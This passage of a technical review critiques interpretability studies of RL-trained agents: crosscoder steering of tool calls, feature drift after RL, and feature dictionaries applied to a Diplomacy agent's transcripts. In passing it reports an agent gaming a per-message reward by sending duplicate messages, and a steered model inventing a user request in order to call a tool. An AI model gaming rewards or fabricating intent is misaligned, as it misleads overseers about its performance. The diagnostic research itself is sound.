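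The team trained 48 crosscoders and tested each on 100 prompts that listed available tools. Under their main score, tool correctness, a response counted as correct if it named one of the listed tools, whether or not that tool suited the request or returned a useful result.

Replacing the trained model's activations with their crosscoder reconstructions, without editing any features, raised this score from 19% to 50.1% on average, and all 48 crosscoders improved it. The team suggests that the dictionary removes irrelevant information, but the result also means the reconstruction doesn't preserve the original agent's behaviour. The effect of any later feature edit therefore needs to be measured against a baseline that uses the reconstruction alone.

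The team ranked the features reserved for the trained model by how differently they responded to tool-use text and general text. To steer the model, they multiplied the top feature's strength by 32 by adding 31 times its current contribution to the activation. This raised the score by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 to 82. With an ordinary crosscoder, steering one feature raised the score by 47.5 points, and steering 33 features raised it by 70. Steering one reserved feature raised the score by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested.

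The baseline for the 65-point gain is unclear. The paper's formula adds the edit to the original activation, but its worked example compares the edited model with the reconstruction. On the 100-prompt test, reconstruction with the same crosscoder scored 57%, so the largest possible gain over that baseline would be 43 points. The 65-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of features and strengths, and the team has not repeated it on new prompts.

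The controls are weak. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, but they can't write to the trained model, so this result shows only that the software works. The paper reports no control using random directions of the same size, which matters for an edit this strong.

The worked example suggests a narrower interpretation of the feature, consistent with the team's description of it as a detector of tool-call formatting. The prompt lists seven tools but contains no clear request, and the unsteered model reasonably asks what the user wants. The steered model invents a request to split a list into chunks, then calls the matching tool. The score counts the first response as a failure and the second as a success. Strengthening the feature may make the agent call tools when it shouldn't, so a better test would include requests that need no tool.

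The title's claim about what reinforcement learning caused also calls for caution, because the crosscoder's design forces some features to belong to the trained model, and the team did not test how well the base model uses tools with a carefully chosen prompt. The team says that its edits change how readily the model calls tools, and does not claim that the base model lacked the ability to call them.

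In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained two copies of each base model on the same data, one with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning. They fitted a crosscoder to the base model and both trained copies, then measured each version's share of every feature's total decoder weight. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced far fewer features that belonged mainly to one version, which agrees with the small drift that Du and colleagues found.

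Their causal tests are less convincing. They selected questions that the base model answered incorrectly and the trained model answered correctly. Setting 50 features to zero in one trained model made it fail 14–46% of these questions, and strengthening the same features in its base model fixed 21–38%. But because of how the questions were selected, any edit can only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so an edit that made the base model guess among four answers would fix about 25%. The main results don't include an essential control, which is to edit random features.

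### Reading an agent's Diplomacy transcripts

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer task, the game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate by message and then submit orders to their armies and fleets. The agent was Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion weights. It used tools to check the board, send messages, keep a diary and submit orders. A typical transcript was about 50,000 tokens long.

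The dictionary came from Gemma Scope 2 and was made for a different model, Gemma 3 27B. The team ran the transcripts through Gemma in windows of 1,024 tokens and recorded which of the dictionary's 262,000 features were active on the agent's own text. They then used 900 games from a successful run to look for features whose activity rose or fell over 25 batches of training.

A language model described each feature and rated how interesting it was, and the team discarded those rated below 3 out of 5. Single features were often too narrow to be useful, so the team grouped similar ones into *meta-features*. For example, grouping features for Napoleon, royal titles and empire led to the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. For comparison, another pipeline used language models to summarise the games and propose hypotheses directly.

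#### Whether the hypotheses help people

In the first user study, three experts rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, compared with 85% of those from meta-features and 63% of those from single features.

The team then tested whether each hypothesis helped language models decide which of two excerpts came from later in training. Accuracy improved significantly with 26 of 29 hypotheses from meta-features, 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from summaries. But the team chose one excerpt because it contained the behaviour and came from the period when the behaviour was supposedly more common. A model that recognised the behaviour would therefore answer correctly even if the behaviour was equally common throughout training. When the team checked this by choosing both excerpts at random, hypotheses improved accuracy by only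 about 7 or 8 percentage points on average.

In the second user study, 32 people did the same task. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from the dictionary improved their accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. The best, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28. With only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, individual results are uncertain. Still, most of the hypotheses that experts rated most helpful did not help people make predictions, so ratings alone are a poor test of whether a hypothesis is useful.

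#### What the 14.2% gain tests

Finally, the team added ten behaviours to the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France, with three example messages for each. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports ten games per condition and a t-statistic of 2.91. With the reported standard deviations of 2.24 and 8.06, however, ten games would give a t-statistic of about 2.1, which is borderline significant, while 20 would give 2.91. If the stated number of games is right, the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.006 suggests.

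The experiment tests whether the findings contain useful advice. It changes the text that the agent reads but doesn't set any feature to a chosen strength. It can't show that the trained agent has a feature for ultimatums or uses one to choose its moves, because the features come from Gemma and the agent is Qwen3. To test that, researchers would need a dictionary for Qwen3's activations, and would have to edit the relevant feature during play and compare the effect with that of a random edit.

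Even as a test of advice, the experiment can't separate the effect of the hypotheses from that of the examples, because the agent may have benefited from copying messages written by a trained player. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany and taking calculated risks, also match hypotheses from the summaries, although the paper attributes all ten to meta-features. A fairer control prompt would omit the hypotheses and contain the same number of messages from the trained agent, chosen at random.

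#### Finding problems during training

The transcripts also helped identify problems in training. The agent received a small reward for each message, and one feature showed that the agent had begun sending duplicates. It also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both patterns.

A classifier using 20 features could distinguish the successful run from a failed one starting at batch 6, three batches before their rewards diverged. The main signal was that only the successful agent learned to use the tool for ending a phase. This helps diagnose the failure, but one run of each kind isn't enough to show that the classifier can predict failure in new runs. Counting calls to that tool might have given the same warning without a feature dictionary.

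### Long tasks with tools and many turns

None of these experiments measures how editing a feature affects a long task. Du and colleagues use problems that need one response and no tools. Shportko and colleagues score a single response of at most 200 tokens and never run the tool, so the agent doesn't have to deal with an error message or decide when to stop. Yan and colleagues use long games with real consequences, but they apply their dictionary to short windows of the agent's text. If the agent promises peace and attacks 20,000 tokens later, no window contains both events.

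The volume of data is another obstacle. A transcript of 50,000 tokens with 128 active features per token produces 6.4 million feature activations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reduces this number by averaging the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and training a dictionary on the averages. For a transcript with 200 turns, this would leave 25,600 feature activations. In one example, the turn-averaged dictionary identified an answer as incorrect, while an ordinary dictionary found only features for digits and numerical reasoning.

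Averaging can hide brief events, such as one wrong number in a tool call. Der and colleagues also trained a combined dictionary in which half the features reconstruct the turn's average and all of them reconstruct individual tokens. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, almost the same as the ordinary dictionary's 0.162. They developed these methods on chat transcripts, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on an agent's tool calls and error messages.

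As with robot policies, an experimenter could restart the agent from a saved point and compare edited and unedited runs. If the agent uses tools, the saved point must include both the conversation and the state of the software environment. The experimenter could score the finished task, unnecessary tool calls, and recovery from errors to measure effects that don't appear in a single response.
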